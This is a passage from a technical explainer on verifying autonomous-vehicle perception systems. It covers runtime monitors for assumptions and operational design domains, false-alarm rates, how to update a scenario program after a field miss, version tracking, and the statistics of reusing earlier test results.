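After release, the vehicle can check some of its assumptions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposes *introspective environment modelling*, in which developers look for assumptions that guarantee the property and that the system can check efficiently while running. Ideally these are the weakest such assumptions, because stronger ones would raise alarms in conditions the system can handle. The authors had managed this only in simple cases.

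Developers can also make the assumption about the network's outputs, so that they don't have to describe the weather. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to compute the weakest assumption about a network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that a network always meets this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs while the system runs. In the stopped car example, the monitor might flag a car that disappears between two frames. If the detector never finds the car, its output is the same as on an empty road, and the monitor would need another sensor to distinguish the two cases.

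A monitor can also be trained to predict, from a sequence of observations, when the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) describes how to train such a monitor and improve it with counterexamples. The method does not require access to the internals of the machine-learning component.

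All these monitors depend on what the vehicle can observe. It can measure rain with a rain sensor, darkness with a light sensor and the gap with radar, but it cannot easily recognise an unfamiliar printed pattern as an attack. Checking the program's probabilities also requires data from a fleet rather than a single vehicle. If hard rain accounts for 10 per cent of encounters with stopped cars, 1,000 recorded encounters should normally include between 81 and 119 in hard rain. A count of 200 would show that the weight is wrong for that fleet.

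Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the vehicle is outside its assumed conditions for 0.1 per cent of its driving time, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of those moments but raises an alarm during 1 per cent of normal driving. Only about one alarm in 12 is correct. If the car slows down or hands over control at every alarm, drivers may try to switch the monitor off. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing monitors for missed changes, false alarms and delay, because a change in conditions does not always affect the system's performance.

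### Updating the program after a field finding

When a vehicle misses a stopped car on the road, the supplier should first find out whether the program could have generated the scene, using the membership test described earlier. What has to change depends on the answer:

| Finding | What to change | Effect on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in the support, and the detector also fails in simulation | Usually the detector | They do not apply to the new detector |
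| Scene in the support, but the detector passes in simulation | Rendering or sensor model | Results for similar conditions are in doubt |
| Scene in the ODD but outside the support | Program | They apply only to the old program |
| Scene outside the ODD | Monitor, or the vehicle's response to it | They still apply |
| New poster pattern that the threat assumption allows | List of patterns in the program | They do not cover the new pattern |
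| New kind of attack, such as a projector | Threat assumption, if both parties agree | They apply only to the old assumption |

In the first case, the requirement may permit the miss, so the supplier needs to test more scenes like it before deciding whether there is a fault.

Anything that changes should get a new version number, and every test result should list the versions used. Otherwise "passed `stopped_car.scenic`" could refer to the program before or after someone added night scenes. The record should also include the monitor's version, because if the monitor allows heavier rain than the program covers, the vehicle could drive in untested conditions without triggering an alarm.

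The supplier can sometimes reuse old results. Suppose the detector had no misses in 3,000 random scenes from the old program, and the new program adds night as 20 per cent of scenes without changing the mix of the rest. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the old tests limit the miss rate by day to 0.123 per cent. The average can then stay within 0.5 per cent as long as the detector misses no more than

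(0.5% − 0.8 × 0.123%) / 0.2 ≈ 2.0%

of cars at night. Showing this at 97.5 per cent confidence takes 182 night scenes without a miss, and both limits then hold together at 95 per cent confidence. A full retest would need at least 598 scenes.

This calculation assumes that the detector and simulator have not changed. Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole system, whereas a supplier that has tested components separately only needs to retest those that changed. If the supplier retrains the detector, it can keep its braking results but not its detection results. A simulator update is harder to judge because it may improve night scenes and alter daytime ones without anyone noticing.

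Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to develop methods for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change. They propose making a controlled change, retesting only the parts that seem affected, and comparing the result with a full retest to see which changed verdicts the shorter test missed. Until suppliers have results from such comparisons, they could rerun a random sample of old scenes after each simulator update and look for changed verdicts. If no verdict changes in a sample of 598 scenes, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that the update alters at most 0.5 per cent of verdicts. That limit equals the whole allowance for missed cars, so a detector that only just passed would need a new acceptance test.
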